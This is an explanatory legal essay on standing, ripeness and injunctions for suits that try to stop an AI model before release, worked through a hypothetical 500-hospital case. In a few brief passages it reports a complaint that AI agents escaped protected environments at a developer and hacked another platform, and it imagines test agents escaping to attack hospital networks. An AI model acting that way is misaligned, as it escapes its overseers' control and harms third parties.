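# Legal barriers to challenging AI systems before they are deployed

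## What does it take to challenge an AI system before it is deployed?

A pre-deployment challenge is a legal action that tries to stop an AI model, or to attach conditions to it, before anyone puts it to use. Courts rarely see such actions. They usually deal with harm that has already happened or is about to happen. Typically, someone gets hurt and sues, and a judge or jury decides who pays. Suing after the harm works for car crashes and defective ladders, but it works less well for a highly capable AI model, because the worst harm from one might be too large for anyone to pay for, or might follow from a release that nobody can undo.

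A model's developer is the company that trains it. Deployment means using the model inside that company or releasing it. Release means making the model available to the public, either as an online service or as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. It is the most important remedy before release, because there is no damage yet to compensate.

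### What the suit attacks, and who brings it

A plaintiff can challenge a private developer's decision to train or release a model, a government's decision to approve, buy or use one, or a law about AI. Different people tend to sue over each.

Most suits against developers come from people who say a model has already hurt them. In April 2026 families sued OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of negligence for not telling the authorities about the shooter, whose account had been flagged for planning gun violence. Two months earlier a San Francisco court had ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026). State governments sue as well. The Florida Department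 of Legal Affairs went to court in June 2026 to stop OpenAI practices it considers deceptive and to end a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. All of these cases concern a product already on the market.

Few plaintiffs have sued to prevent harm from AI before it happens. Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii lawyer representing himself, asked a federal court in May 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company showed it had comprehensive safety measures in place. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) because Hunt lacked standing, the right to sue, which in federal court requires an actual or imminent injury. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued in state court instead, asking a San Francisco judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying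 new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

When a government makes the decision, the most likely plaintiff is a company that wants the government's business. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. People who object to the government's use of a model have fewer legal options. *The Limits of Liability* (Weil, 2024) points out that the law shields many governments from damages by default, and that officials respond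 to political incentives more than to economic ones. Damages therefore do little to restrain governments, and an objector has to challenge the decision itself. In US courts that normally means waiting for a final agency action, a completed decision with legal consequences.

AI laws draw lawsuits from the people they would restrict. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's laws on election deepfakes, reasoning that such broad rules could chill parody and satire. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, brought the Hawaii case. Developers could likewise challenge a law that required their systems to pass a check before release.

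So far, the plaintiffs who have got furthest before any injury has occurred are publishers objecting to restraints on themselves. It is much harder to show how a future model will harm a particular member of the public than to show how a restraint harms the person under it.

### Control before the harm and control after it

Lawyers call controls that apply before a harm *ex ante* and those that apply after it *ex post*. Curl and Rozenshtein classify licensing, testing before deployment and limits on a model's capabilities as mostly ex ante, and duties to report incidents or take down content as mostly ex post. Damages are a mix of the two, because they are awarded after the injury but the prospect of paying them gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand.

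There are good arguments for waiting until harm occurs. An ex ante rule has to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, it can easily forbid too much. A society that responds to actual harms can learn from them and adjust. Curl and Rozenshtein think the balance tips toward prevention when a harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast for any remedy to keep up. They also consider who bears the burden first. The developer pays to comply with an ex ante rule and typically passes the cost on to customers, while under an ex post system the victims bear the harm first and then have to find a lawyer and wait.

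Damages have a further weakness when the possible harm is more than the developer could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 1% of everything it owns, so other people bear at least nine-tenths of the risk. If the possible damage doubles to $2 trillion, the developer's expected loss stays the same. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* uses the example of a system that kills a million people to argue that, once the harm is enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse things could get. The essay proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation in order to punish. For these to help, a court would have to award them over a smaller accident, while the company could still pay.

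Insurance would normally stretch what a company can pay, but it may not stretch far enough here. In the prospectus for its share sale, Nolan reports, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain why by comparison with insurance against hacking, a line of business in which insurers have struggled for two decades. They lack data on how often incidents happen, they cannot easily tell a careful client from a careless one, and because so many clients depend on the same few suppliers, one failure can produce a flood of claims at once. AI has the same problems, and probably worse. (Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for visible and frequent accidents, such as crashes of self-driving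 cars, which insurers may well learn to price.)

Several proposals to fill the gap borrow from nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would require developers to carry insurance and cap their liability well above what they could pay from their own funds. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* would have Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses private insurers cannot cover. Either would leave victims better off, and compulsory insurance would make developers bear more of the risk through their premiums, but neither would let anyone stop a particular release.

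Existing penalties are also far smaller than the harm. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers, caps penalties at $1 million, even when an incident leaves over 50 people dead or does damage above $1 billion. That cap is 0.1% of $1 billion. Schwarcz and Wolff, who give these figures, still defend the law because it is meant to make companies report their risks and so build up the data that insurers and regulators lack.

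The other problem with acting late is that some releases are permanent. A company can switch off an online service or block some of its users, but it cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks of published weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. An injunction issued the day after publication would bind the developer but would not remove the existing copies.

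### Training, internal deployment and release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the stages a model goes through: data collection, pre-training, post-training and fine-tuning, integration into a product, deployment and release, and then monitoring and updates. For someone considering a lawsuit, the points that matter are training, internal deployment and release.

A court order against training a model would prevent the most harm, since a model that does not exist cannot escape, leak or fall into the wrong hands, but it is also the hardest order to justify. Outsiders seldom know what a company is training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that how models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict, even for their developers. A plaintiff at this stage therefore has little to offer a court beyond a forecast of what the model might do.

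Internal deployment gets less attention than release and probably deserves more. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of protected environments within OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus says that its models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, so misbehaviour in internal use could introduce flaws into later models.

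Developers' own rules already recognise that a model can be dangerous before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for safeguards before deployment once a model reached "High" capability, and during development as well once it reached "Critical" capability, whether or not the company planned to deploy it. Anthropic (2026), in a policy proposal that follows SB 53, defines catastrophic risk to include a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". But outsiders cannot learn from such a definition which models a company is running internally. The Singapore Consensus lists, among the research still to do, infrastructure that would make outside authorities aware of internal deployments above a regulatory threshold. Until such infrastructure exists, most internal deployments will become known only if the company discloses them or something goes wrong.

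Release is the most visible moment, so it is the most natural time to sue. How much time the plaintiff has depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer offers it as a service, a court can still do some good by ordering it withdrawn a month later, but if the developer publishes the weights, the plaintiff has to win before publication.

### Four requirements

An effective challenge before deployment requires a decision that can be contested, a person entitled to contest it, a record, and a body that can delay deployment while the challenge is decided.

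A private release may well lack a decision that can be challenged. The company may choose to go ahead in a meeting, leaving no public document to contest, and there may be no legal standard for when a model is fit to release. Hunt had to rely on claims such as public nuisance, defective design and failure to warn, which courts mostly apply to products that have already hurt someone. A licence or permit would supply a dated decision and a legal test. The decision also has to be firm enough for a judge to rule on, a requirement lawyers call ripeness.

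Next, the law has to entitle somebody to complain. Courts usually call this standing, and Hunt's case ended on that question. It also arises outside the courts, because a statute that sets up a review must say whether members of the public may take part in it or appeal.

The record is the evidence and findings on which a court or agency bases its decision. Before release, the developer holds nearly all of it, since it runs the tests and chooses what to publish. Even the full results may not settle much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

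Finally, something has to stop the developer from deploying the model while the challenge is being decided. A court can do this with a preliminary injunction, but the plaintiff has to ask for one and persuade the judge early in the case. Hunt asked for one when he first sued, on 6 May 2025, but his request lapsed when he rewrote his complaint, and he did not renew it. The judge dismissed the case on 17 September, 134 days after it began, and no order restrained OpenAI during that time. A licensing agency is in a stronger position because the developer has to wait for the agency's approval.

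A challenge that lacks any one of these four elements is likely to fail or to succeed too late. For example, a plaintiff with standing and excellent evidence but no way to delay the release may win only after the model has been widely downloaded.

### An invented example: the 500 hospitals

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a new model in 30 days. The developer's own tests indicate that the release would add one percentage point to each hospital's annual risk of a serious intrusion into its computer systems. An association of 500 hospitals learns of the results. The model has not yet harmed any of the association's members.

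The association as a whole faces a large risk. Its five hundred hospitals each have an extra 1% chance of an intrusion each year, so it can expect about five additional intrusions a year. If the intrusions are independent, the probability of at least one in the first year is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. For any single hospital, though, there is a 99% chance that the release will make no difference that year, and nobody can say in advance which hospitals will be affected. Independence is also a generous assumption, because hospitals often run the same software and a single flaw could expose many of them together. The average would still be five a year, but more years would have few or no additional intrusions and some would have far more than five.

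A developer would realistically have estimates of this general kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from several risks, including cyber offence, and that its modelling of these risks informs how it evaluates them before deployment. A real estimate would be less tidy, because going from a model's score on a hacking test to the yearly risk to a particular hospital requires assumptions about who the attackers are, what they could already do without the model, and how quickly hospitals patch their systems. The developer would dispute each of these assumptions, and the association would have 30 days to answer.

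## Who may sue over a harm that has not happened yet?

Suppose the hospital association sues in federal court during the first week of those 30 days. Before the judge considers hacking tests or software patches, the association must show that it has standing. Article III of the US Constitution imposes this requirement by limiting federal courts to real disputes. A plaintiff without standing cannot get a ruling on whether the release would be lawful, however strong the rest of the case.

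The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff needs an "injury in fact" that is concrete (real, not abstract), particularised (it affects the plaintiff personally) and either actual or imminent. The injury must also be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. In *Lujan*, a wildlife group objected to a rule under which federal agencies no longer had to consult the Interior Department about endangered species before funding projects abroad. Two of its members said they had travelled to see the animals' habitats and hoped to go back some day. The Court found "some day" too vague to make an injury imminent. It also held that Congress could not remove the injury requirement by statute, so the group could not rely on the Endangered Species Act's provision allowing "any person" to sue.

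### How likely must the harm be?

The Supreme Court gave its strictest answer in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers and human-rights groups who often spoke with people abroad challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners' communications, arguing that the government would probably pick up their own calls. The Court held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on too many guesses. For the plaintiffs to be harmed, the government would have to target their particular contacts, choose this law over its other surveillance powers, get approval from a special court, succeed in intercepting communications, and pick up the plaintiffs' own among them.

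In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted less: a "substantial risk" of harm that leads people to spend money on avoiding it. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court unanimously treated either standard as enough. The plaintiff, an anti-abortion group, wanted to accuse a congressman of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion but feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false campaign statements. The Court let the group sue without waiting to be prosecuted because the threat was credible.

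The U.S. Supreme Court has never put a number on "substantial risk". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), called the standard "not especially exacting". She wrote that a plaintiff needs more than conjecture but does not have to show that the harm is certain, and may rely on statistics. She cited a 2019 census case in which states produced evidence that a citizenship question would lower response rates among noncitizen households, and that undercounting those households by as little as 2% would cost some states federal money. Her reading should encourage a plaintiff who has a developer's test results. But the states in the census case could show that they would probably lose money, whereas a hospital facing an extra 1% risk will probably lose nothing.

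The Court's majority has also read the tests strictly of late. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. California* (2026), 23 states and the District of Columbia had challenged an executive order that, among other things, told the Postal Service to propose new rules for mail-in ballots. The majority thought the states probably lacked standing, because the Postal Service might not propose a rule, might change it after public comment, might never finish it, or might finish one that did the states no harm. It refused to allow judges to keep "stacking hypothetical on hypothetical". (This was an emergency ruling on whether to suspend an injunction, so it concerned the likely outcome and did not finally decide the case.)

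The hospitals' chain of events is shorter than the states'. The developer has announced the release, so that step is close to certain. Attackers would then have to obtain the model, use it to do something they could not otherwise have done, choose one of the association's members and breach its systems. These later steps depend on the decisions of strangers, and courts dislike standing theories that require guessing what those decisions will be.

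They do not always reject them, however. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), fuel producers challenged the federal government's approval of California rules that required carmakers to sell more electric cars. The rules did not regulate the fuel producers, who would lose money only because of what carmakers and drivers did. The Court held 7–2 that the producers had standing. Pilchen and Bunger (2025), in *Supreme Court Clarifies Standing for Regulatory Challenges*, report that judges may draw "predictable, commonsense inferences" about how others will behave. It seems to be such an inference that criminals will use a better hacking tool once they have one, but it is weaker than the inference about carmakers, who had a legal duty to change what they made. The association's strongest point is that the 1% estimate comes from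 the developer's own tests, so the developer cannot easily dismiss it as a critic's speculation.

The association also benefits from asking for an injunction rather than damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, but had sent the reports of only 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The Court denied damages over those reports to the other 6,332. It said that a risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", but that risk alone, without some separate injury, does not entitle anyone to damages. An injunction therefore suits a plaintiff who sues before deployment. If the hospitals lose and the harm never occurs, they cannot later claim damages for a year of exposure to the risk.

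### Spending money to avoid the risk

The association might be able to turn its risk into a present injury by paying for protection. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), alfalfa farmers had standing to challenge the government's approval of a genetically modified variety. They had shown a reasonable probability that bees would carry its pollen into their fields, and they were already paying for tests and other precautions. Hospitals that buy extra security before a release seem to be in a similar position.

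The comparison works only if the risk is already substantial. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bost* decision repeated that nobody can "manufacture standing" by choosing to spend money, and that the spending must respond to a substantial risk of some other harm. In *Trump v. California*, the states' preparations for the Postal Service's rule did not matter, even if they were sensible.

Suppose a serious intrusion would cost a hospital $10 million. An extra 1% chance of one each year is an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and a careful hospital would pay up to about that much to remove it. An insurer or an accountant would treat that spending as a real cost. But a judge following *Clapper* would call it self-inflicted unless 1% is a "substantial risk", so pointing to the spending doesn't spare the hospital from having to show that the risk is substantial.

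Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Bost*, which Justice Elena Kagan joined, is more generous to plaintiffs. She would have based standing on the money a congressman's campaign spent watching the vote count, partly because campaigns normally spend money this way. Re, in *Standing in and after Bost*, points out that the lawyers in *Clapper* could have made the same argument, since a careful lawyer would not discuss a sensitive case over a line the government might be monitoring. He takes her opinion as a sign that *Clapper* is losing force. If he is right, a hospital could strengthen its case by showing that hospitals generally buy protection when a new hacking-capable model appears, though only two justices signed the opinion.

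### One hospital or five hundred

The association's best argument is that, if the intrusions are independent, at least one member is almost certain to suffer an additional one within a year. But an association can sue on its members' behalf only if at least one of them could have sued alone, so the argument depends on whether near-certainty about the group counts when no single hospital faces more than an extra 1% risk.

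In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the group's size count. The Council, an environmental organisation, objected to exemptions that allowed farmers to go on using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate before the court, the exemptions gave each person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of developing nonfatal skin cancer. The Council had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would get skin cancer because of the rule, and they found standing. (The Council then lost the case on other grounds.)

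By that reasoning, the hospitals easily have standing. Each faces an extra risk of 1 in 100 every year, which is 2,000 times the lifetime risk in the pesticide case, and the association expects five additional intrusions a year.

In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an organization cannot sue just because some of its members will probably be harmed. Environmental groups had challenged Forest Service rules that let small timber sales and fire-recovery projects go ahead without public notice or appeal. The Sierra Club alone had more than 700,000 members, and Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought it very likely that some of them would visit a forest affected by one of these projects. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the five-justice majority that accepting this kind of probability "would make a mockery of our prior cases". The groups had to name a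 member who would be harmed. They had named one earlier, but the parties had settled the dispute over the site he cared about.

Read that way, *Summers* bars the association's suit, because the association cannot say which five hospitals will suffer the intrusions. But Scalia allowed an exception for cases in which the challenged conduct affects every member, and the association has a decent argument that it fits. Most Sierra Club members would never go near an affected site, and nobody knew who would. All 500 hospitals, by contrast, would bear the extra risk from the day of release, just as all of the Council's members lived under the same ozone layer, so the association could name any of them. A court would still have to decide whether a 1% risk is an injury.

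Even the Washington court has become less generous on this point. In *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), which concerned warning lights for underinflated tyres, it required both a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. Suppose releasing a model adds one percentage point to a hospital's annual chance of a serious intrusion. If the chance was 1%, it doubles, but only to 2%. If it was 10%, it rises to 11%, which is a higher total but a much smaller proportional increase. Over ten years, the extra 1% a year adds up to about 9.6%, but the developer would reply that attackers will have moved on to other models long before then.

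The hospitals could plausibly win this argument before some judges, but the outcome would probably depend heavily on which appeals court heard the case.

### When everyone faces the same harm

Federal courts also reject "generalised grievances", meaning complaints that the plaintiff shares with the public at large. Taken literally, this rule would severely hinder lawsuits to prevent a catastrophe, because the more people a release endangers, the harder it would be for any of them to sue.

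In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), the Supreme Court reasoned that if widespread harm defeated standing, nobody could question "the most injurious and widespread Government actions". A footnote in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) gives the example of a mass tort, such as a chemical leak that poisons a town, where many people suffer the same kind of injury but each is hurt individually. The rule should instead exclude complaints that allege no personal injury, such as a complaint that the government is breaking the law or that a company is behaving irresponsibly.

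The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) shows how many challenges the standing requirement can exclude. A preservation group sued to stop construction of a White House ballroom. For standing, it relied on one member, an architectural historian who regularly visited the area and said the new building would spoil the view. The Court found, five to four, that she probably lacked standing because distress and distaste are not injuries, even when an expert feels them. The majority worried that otherwise virtually every citizen could challenge virtually every government action. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought her interest in looking at the White House was as concrete as a naturalist's interest in looking at a crocodile.

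Michael Dorf, a law professor, goes further in Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026). He considers standing doctrine an invention of the Supreme Court that Congress ought to be able to override, and says virtually no other constitutional democracy has limits as strict. In one of his examples, a person can sue to protect polar bears under *Lujan* if they have firm plans to see the bears up close, but not if they merely care about the bears' survival.

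An AI safety researcher who is alarmed by a planned release is in much the same position as the historian, and would probably lose. A person who says that the release might kill her has a different kind of claim, because death is about as concrete and personal as an injury can be, even if her neighbours would die too. The bar on generalised grievances should therefore not defeat her claim. She still has to show that the danger is imminent and substantial, and her case will usually fail on that point.

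*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best precedent for a plaintiff suing over a harm that has not happened yet. Massachusetts sued because the federal government had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the state had standing because it owned coastal land that it was already losing to the rising sea, and that it did not matter how many others shared the risk. "The risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real," the majority wrote. In a footnote, it quoted an appeals court's view that the more drastic the injury, "the lesser the increment in probability necessary to establish standing".

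That footnote amounts to a sliding scale, which would greatly help plaintiffs challenging an AI release. If a release added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, each person's added risk of death would be 20 times the skin-cancer risk that was enough in the pesticide case, and the harm would be far worse. But the later *Clapper* decision did not apply such a scale. A plaintiff also could not prove the 1 in 10,000 figure. A hospital's risk can at least be estimated from past intrusions, but there are no past human extinctions to base an estimate on, so a judge could fairly call the number conjecture.

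Massachusetts also had advantages that an ordinary plaintiff lacks. It was a state, and the Court said that states deserve special consideration. Some of the harm had already begun. Congress had given it a right to challenge the agency's decision, and a plaintiff with such a procedural right faces a looser test of how soon the harm will come and how surely a court can prevent it. In *Lujan*, the Court gave the example of someone living next to the site of a proposed dam, who can insist on an environmental study even though the study may not stop the dam and the dam may be years from completion.

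### How Hunt v. OpenAI came out

Tamlyn Hunt's suit ran into nearly all of these rules. He said AI could disrupt professional jobs and tourism in Hawaii, misrepresent Hawaiian culture and language, spread misinformation and deepen inequality. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii italicised each "could" and "may" in his complaint and concluded under *Clapper* that the harms were too speculative.

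The court also found nothing to show that Hunt would suffer differently from any other resident. Hunt argued that his expertise and years of advocacy would be enough under Hawaii's own case law. The judge replied that federal courts apply a stricter rule, and cited the Supreme Court's 2024 abortion-pill decision for the point that people with only moral or policy objections lack standing. She also quoted a California judge who, in dismissing an earlier complaint about AI's risks to humanity, *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), had reminded the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

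The ruling on injury is hard to fault, because the complaint mostly described economic and cultural change across a whole state, and Hunt did not tie it to himself. The ruling on remedy is more troubling for later plaintiffs. OpenAI argued that an order against it would achieve little while other companies kept offering similar systems in Hawaii, and the judge agreed. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where cutting one country's car emissions would only have slowed global warming. The judge distinguished that case because Congress had authorised that kind of challenge, and no statute gave Hunt a comparable right.

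If other courts follow this, each developer can defend itself by pointing to the others, and the defence gets stronger as more companies release dangerous models. Plaintiffs can partly answer it by suing several developers together, as the four nonprofits did in San Francisco, or with evidence that the defendant's model can do something its rivals' models cannot. The hospitals would need that evidence, since their 1% is supposed to be the effect of this particular release.

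The judge gave Hunt a chance to rewrite most of his claims. OpenAI responded in October 2025 that he still had neither an injury nor a remedy, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). Other plaintiffs have faced the same objection over products already in use. Inside Class Actions, a legal blog, describes a July 2026 ruling in *Thele v. Google*, in which users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant in their email and chat by default. The court wanted facts showing that Gemini had accessed or used their data, and showing that it could do so was not enough.

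### Finding a better plaintiff

*Bost* is the most useful recent decision for someone who wants to sue early. Illinois counts mail-in ballots that were sent on time and arrive up to two weeks after election day. Michael Bost, a congressman who had won his previous election with 75% of the vote, challenged the practice without showing that it would make him lose the next one. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a candidate has a personal stake in the rules for counting votes, whether or not they hurt his chances. Chief Justice Roberts compared Bost to a runner whose 100-metre race is extended to 105 metres, and who has a complaint even if the extra distance suits him.

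Roberts's reasoning was partly practical. He wrote that if candidates had to show they were likely to lose, many would sue just before or after the election, when a court can do the least good and the most damage. He also thought judges were poorly placed to predict elections. Someone trying to stop the publication of model weights could make a similar argument about suing after the weights are out. Re suggests that the Court may come to weigh such practical concerns more openly, but for now the rule covers only candidates and vote counting. Seven months later, in *Trump v. California*, the same Court told the states to wait.

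Re also thinks the justices pay more attention than they admit to whether a better plaintiff is available. In *Clapper*, they took care to identify other people who could challenge the surveillance law. Before a system is released, there may be no better plaintiff than the hospitals, which would help their case, but they can still choose carefully which of them should sue.

People who fear a future harm can sometimes sue over a smaller injury that is certain. In the *Duke Power* case of 1978, people living near planned nuclear plants got standing from the plants' everyday effects, such as warming nearby lakes, and did not have to rely on the chance of a meltdown. Releasing model weights has few side effects of that kind, although a data centre might have some.

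The other way is to find out who is most exposed. Suppose the developer's test results show that the model breaks into hospitals through a flaw in one scheduling program, and that only 20 of the 500 hospitals use it. The expected number of additional intrusions is still five a year, but all five now fall on those 20 hospitals, so each faces a 25% risk. A judge could call that substantial without adopting a new theory of standing, and the association could name the members at risk. This argument depends on the test results, which the developer has no general duty to hand over before a lawsuit begins.

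## When is a dispute about an unreleased model ready for a court?

Suppose the association sues on behalf of the 20 hospitals that use the scheduling program, and the judge agrees that a 25% risk is enough for standing. The developer can still object that the dispute is not ripe, meaning that the lawsuit has come too soon. The developer might add safeguards or cancel the release, in which case the court would have spent weeks on a danger that never arose.

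Standing determines who may sue, and ripeness determines when. A ripe case can still become moot if, while it is pending, events settle the dispute or leave the court with nothing useful to order. A harm that is too uncertain to give a plaintiff standing usually makes the case unripe as well, and in *Trump v. New York* (2020) the U.S. Supreme Court treated both requirements as parts of Article III.

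### Two rulings on the same day

The modern test for whether a dispute is ready for a court comes from a case about drug labels. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to print a prescription drug's generic name prominently on its label, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then ordered them to add it every time the brand name appeared. Thirty-seven manufacturers and their trade association sued before the agency had enforced the rule against anyone. Justice Harlan (1967), writing for the Court in *Abbott Laboratories et al. v. Gardner*, held that they did not have to wait for enforcement. He considered whether the issues were fit for a judge to decide and how much hardship a delay would cause.

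The issues were fit for a court to decide because the case depended on a legal question, whether Congress had authorised an "every time" rule, and the government had not tried to defend the rule with facts. The rule was also final, since the agency had published a proposal, considered comments and put the rule into effect.

Waiting would also have hurt the manufacturers. To comply, they had to change their labels and advertisements, destroy printed stock and buy new type. If they refused, they risked prosecution, and a public accusation could do lasting damage in a business that depends on confidence in its products. The government promised during the case that it would not prosecute anyone, but Harlan did not think a promise made after the manufacturers sued should defeat their suit.

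The government also warned that early suits would delay enforcement. Harlan answered that one suit by nearly the whole industry would probably speed it up, and that filing a suit does not suspend the rule. Likewise, even if the hospitals' case is ripe, the developer can go ahead with the release unless the judge orders it to wait.

On the same day, in *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner* (1967), the Court held that a challenge by a group of cosmetics makers was premature. The rule they challenged let the FDA stop certifying a company's colour additives if the company refused inspectors free access to its factories, processes and formulas. The companies said that Congress had repeatedly declined to give the agency this power. Harlan agreed that they had raised a legal question and that the rule was final. But nobody knew whether the agency would ever order such an inspection, or what reasons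 it would give, and he thought a judge would need to understand the agency's enforcement problems and its protections for trade secrets before ruling. Waiting would also cause the companies little hardship. They did not have to do anything in advance, and a company that turned an inspector away would at most lose its certification for a time, and it could promptly challenge that loss.

In a third case that day, the Court let cosmetics makers challenge other colour additive rules that immediately affected their daily business. So a legal question and a final decision are not always enough, and it helps a great deal if the plaintiff has to change something now. Hospitals could say that they have to replace their scheduling programs now. That can easily take longer than 30 days, so a hospital that waits for the release will be exposed for weeks. The developer would reply that the hospitals,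 unlike the drug makers, are under no legal command to do anything.

### The forest plan

A later case about logging in Ohio supports that reply. The Forest Service had adopted a plan that allowed logging on 126,000 of the Wayne National Forest's 178,000 acres and projected that loggers would cut about 8,000 acres in ten years. The Sierra Club argued that the plan favoured clearcutting, which removes nearly all the trees in an area at once. In *Ohio Forestry Assn., Inc. v. Sierra Club* (1998), Justice Breyer wrote for a unanimous Court that the challenge was not ripe.

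The plan made logging more likely, since none could happen without it, but it did not authorise anyone to cut a tree. Before allowing any logging, the Forest Service had to choose a site and a method, check the project against the plan, notify the public and hear objections, study the environmental effects, and make a final decision that opponents could challenge in court. The Sierra Club could therefore sue later, when the harm was closer and more certain, and could challenge the plan itself then if the plan still mattered. An early ruling might also have stopped the agency from correcting its own mistakes, and it would have required judges to assess a technical plan for a whole forest without a particular site to focus on.

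The Sierra Club objected that one suit against the plan would be cheaper than many suits over individual sites. Breyer replied that courts ordinarily accept the cost of repeated lawsuits as the price of avoiding premature ones. (He noted that a failure to follow a required procedure is different, and can be contested as soon as it happens.)

Late in the case, the Sierra Club also argued that the plan would immediately let motorcycles and heavy machinery into the forest. The government conceded that a claim about motorcycles in a bird-watching area would have been ripe at once, but the Court would not consider the argument because the Sierra Club had left it out of its complaint. A plaintiff who wants to sue early should therefore look for harms the decision causes now and plead them from the start.

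By this reasoning, a suit against a developer's general safety policy would probably fail, because the policy only guides later decisions about particular models. A suit against an announced release looks more promising. The Sierra Club lost partly because it could still object at several later steps, but there may be no later step at which to object once a private developer announces a release.

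### Events that may never happen

A long chain of uncertain events can defeat ripeness as well as standing. In *Texas v. United States* (1998), Texas wanted a declaration that it did not need federal approval under the Voting Rights Act before appointing outside managers to run failing school districts. The state could appoint them only if a district fell below its standards and milder measures had failed, and it could not point to any district where this was likely. The Supreme Court held that a claim is not ripe if it rests on events that may not happen as expected, or at all.

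*Trump v. New York* concerned a plan that was much further along. The president had ordered officials to help him leave immigrants without legal status out of the population count used to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, but only as far as was feasible. Nobody knew how many people the government could identify in time. The majority found the case "riddled with contingencies and speculation" and dismissed it in December 2020. The next president revoked the order a month later, before the census results came out, so a ruling on whether it was lawful would have been unnecessary.

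A defendant's stated intention does not by itself make a case ripe. The president had made his wishes clear, but the effect of his order was still uncertain. A developer that has announced a release could similarly say that it hasn't decided which safeguards to include.

### The hospitals' suit at four dates

Harlan devised his test for disputes with government agencies, but judges have similar concerns when one private party sues another. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has warned that a ruling would be an advisory opinion if the facts depended on too many other events. How the test applies to the hospitals depends heavily on when they sue.

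During training, the suit would almost certainly be unripe. The developer has no hacking results for the finished model and may not have decided whether to release it. If there is a one-in-three chance that the model will be able to exploit the scheduling flaw, and a one-in-two chance that the developer would then release it without an effective safeguard, each hospital's 25% risk falls to about 4%. The judge would have little reason to believe either of those two estimates. The hospitals would also lose little by waiting, since they can sue once the developer has test results. As with the motorcycles, they could make a better case about the training itself if it endangered them directly, for example because agents under test had escaped onto the internet and attacked hospital networks.

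After the internal tests, with the release 30 days away, the case is much stronger. The developer has a model, a release date and its own estimate of the danger. Some facts are still in dispute, including how quickly the hospitals could patch the flaw, so the issue is less purely legal than the one in *Abbott*. But waiting would resolve few of these disputes before the release. If the developer says it may still add a safeguard, the judge can ask it to promise not to release the model without one. A binding promise would give the hospitals most of what they wanted, while a refusal would give the judge good reason to treat the decision to release the model as final.

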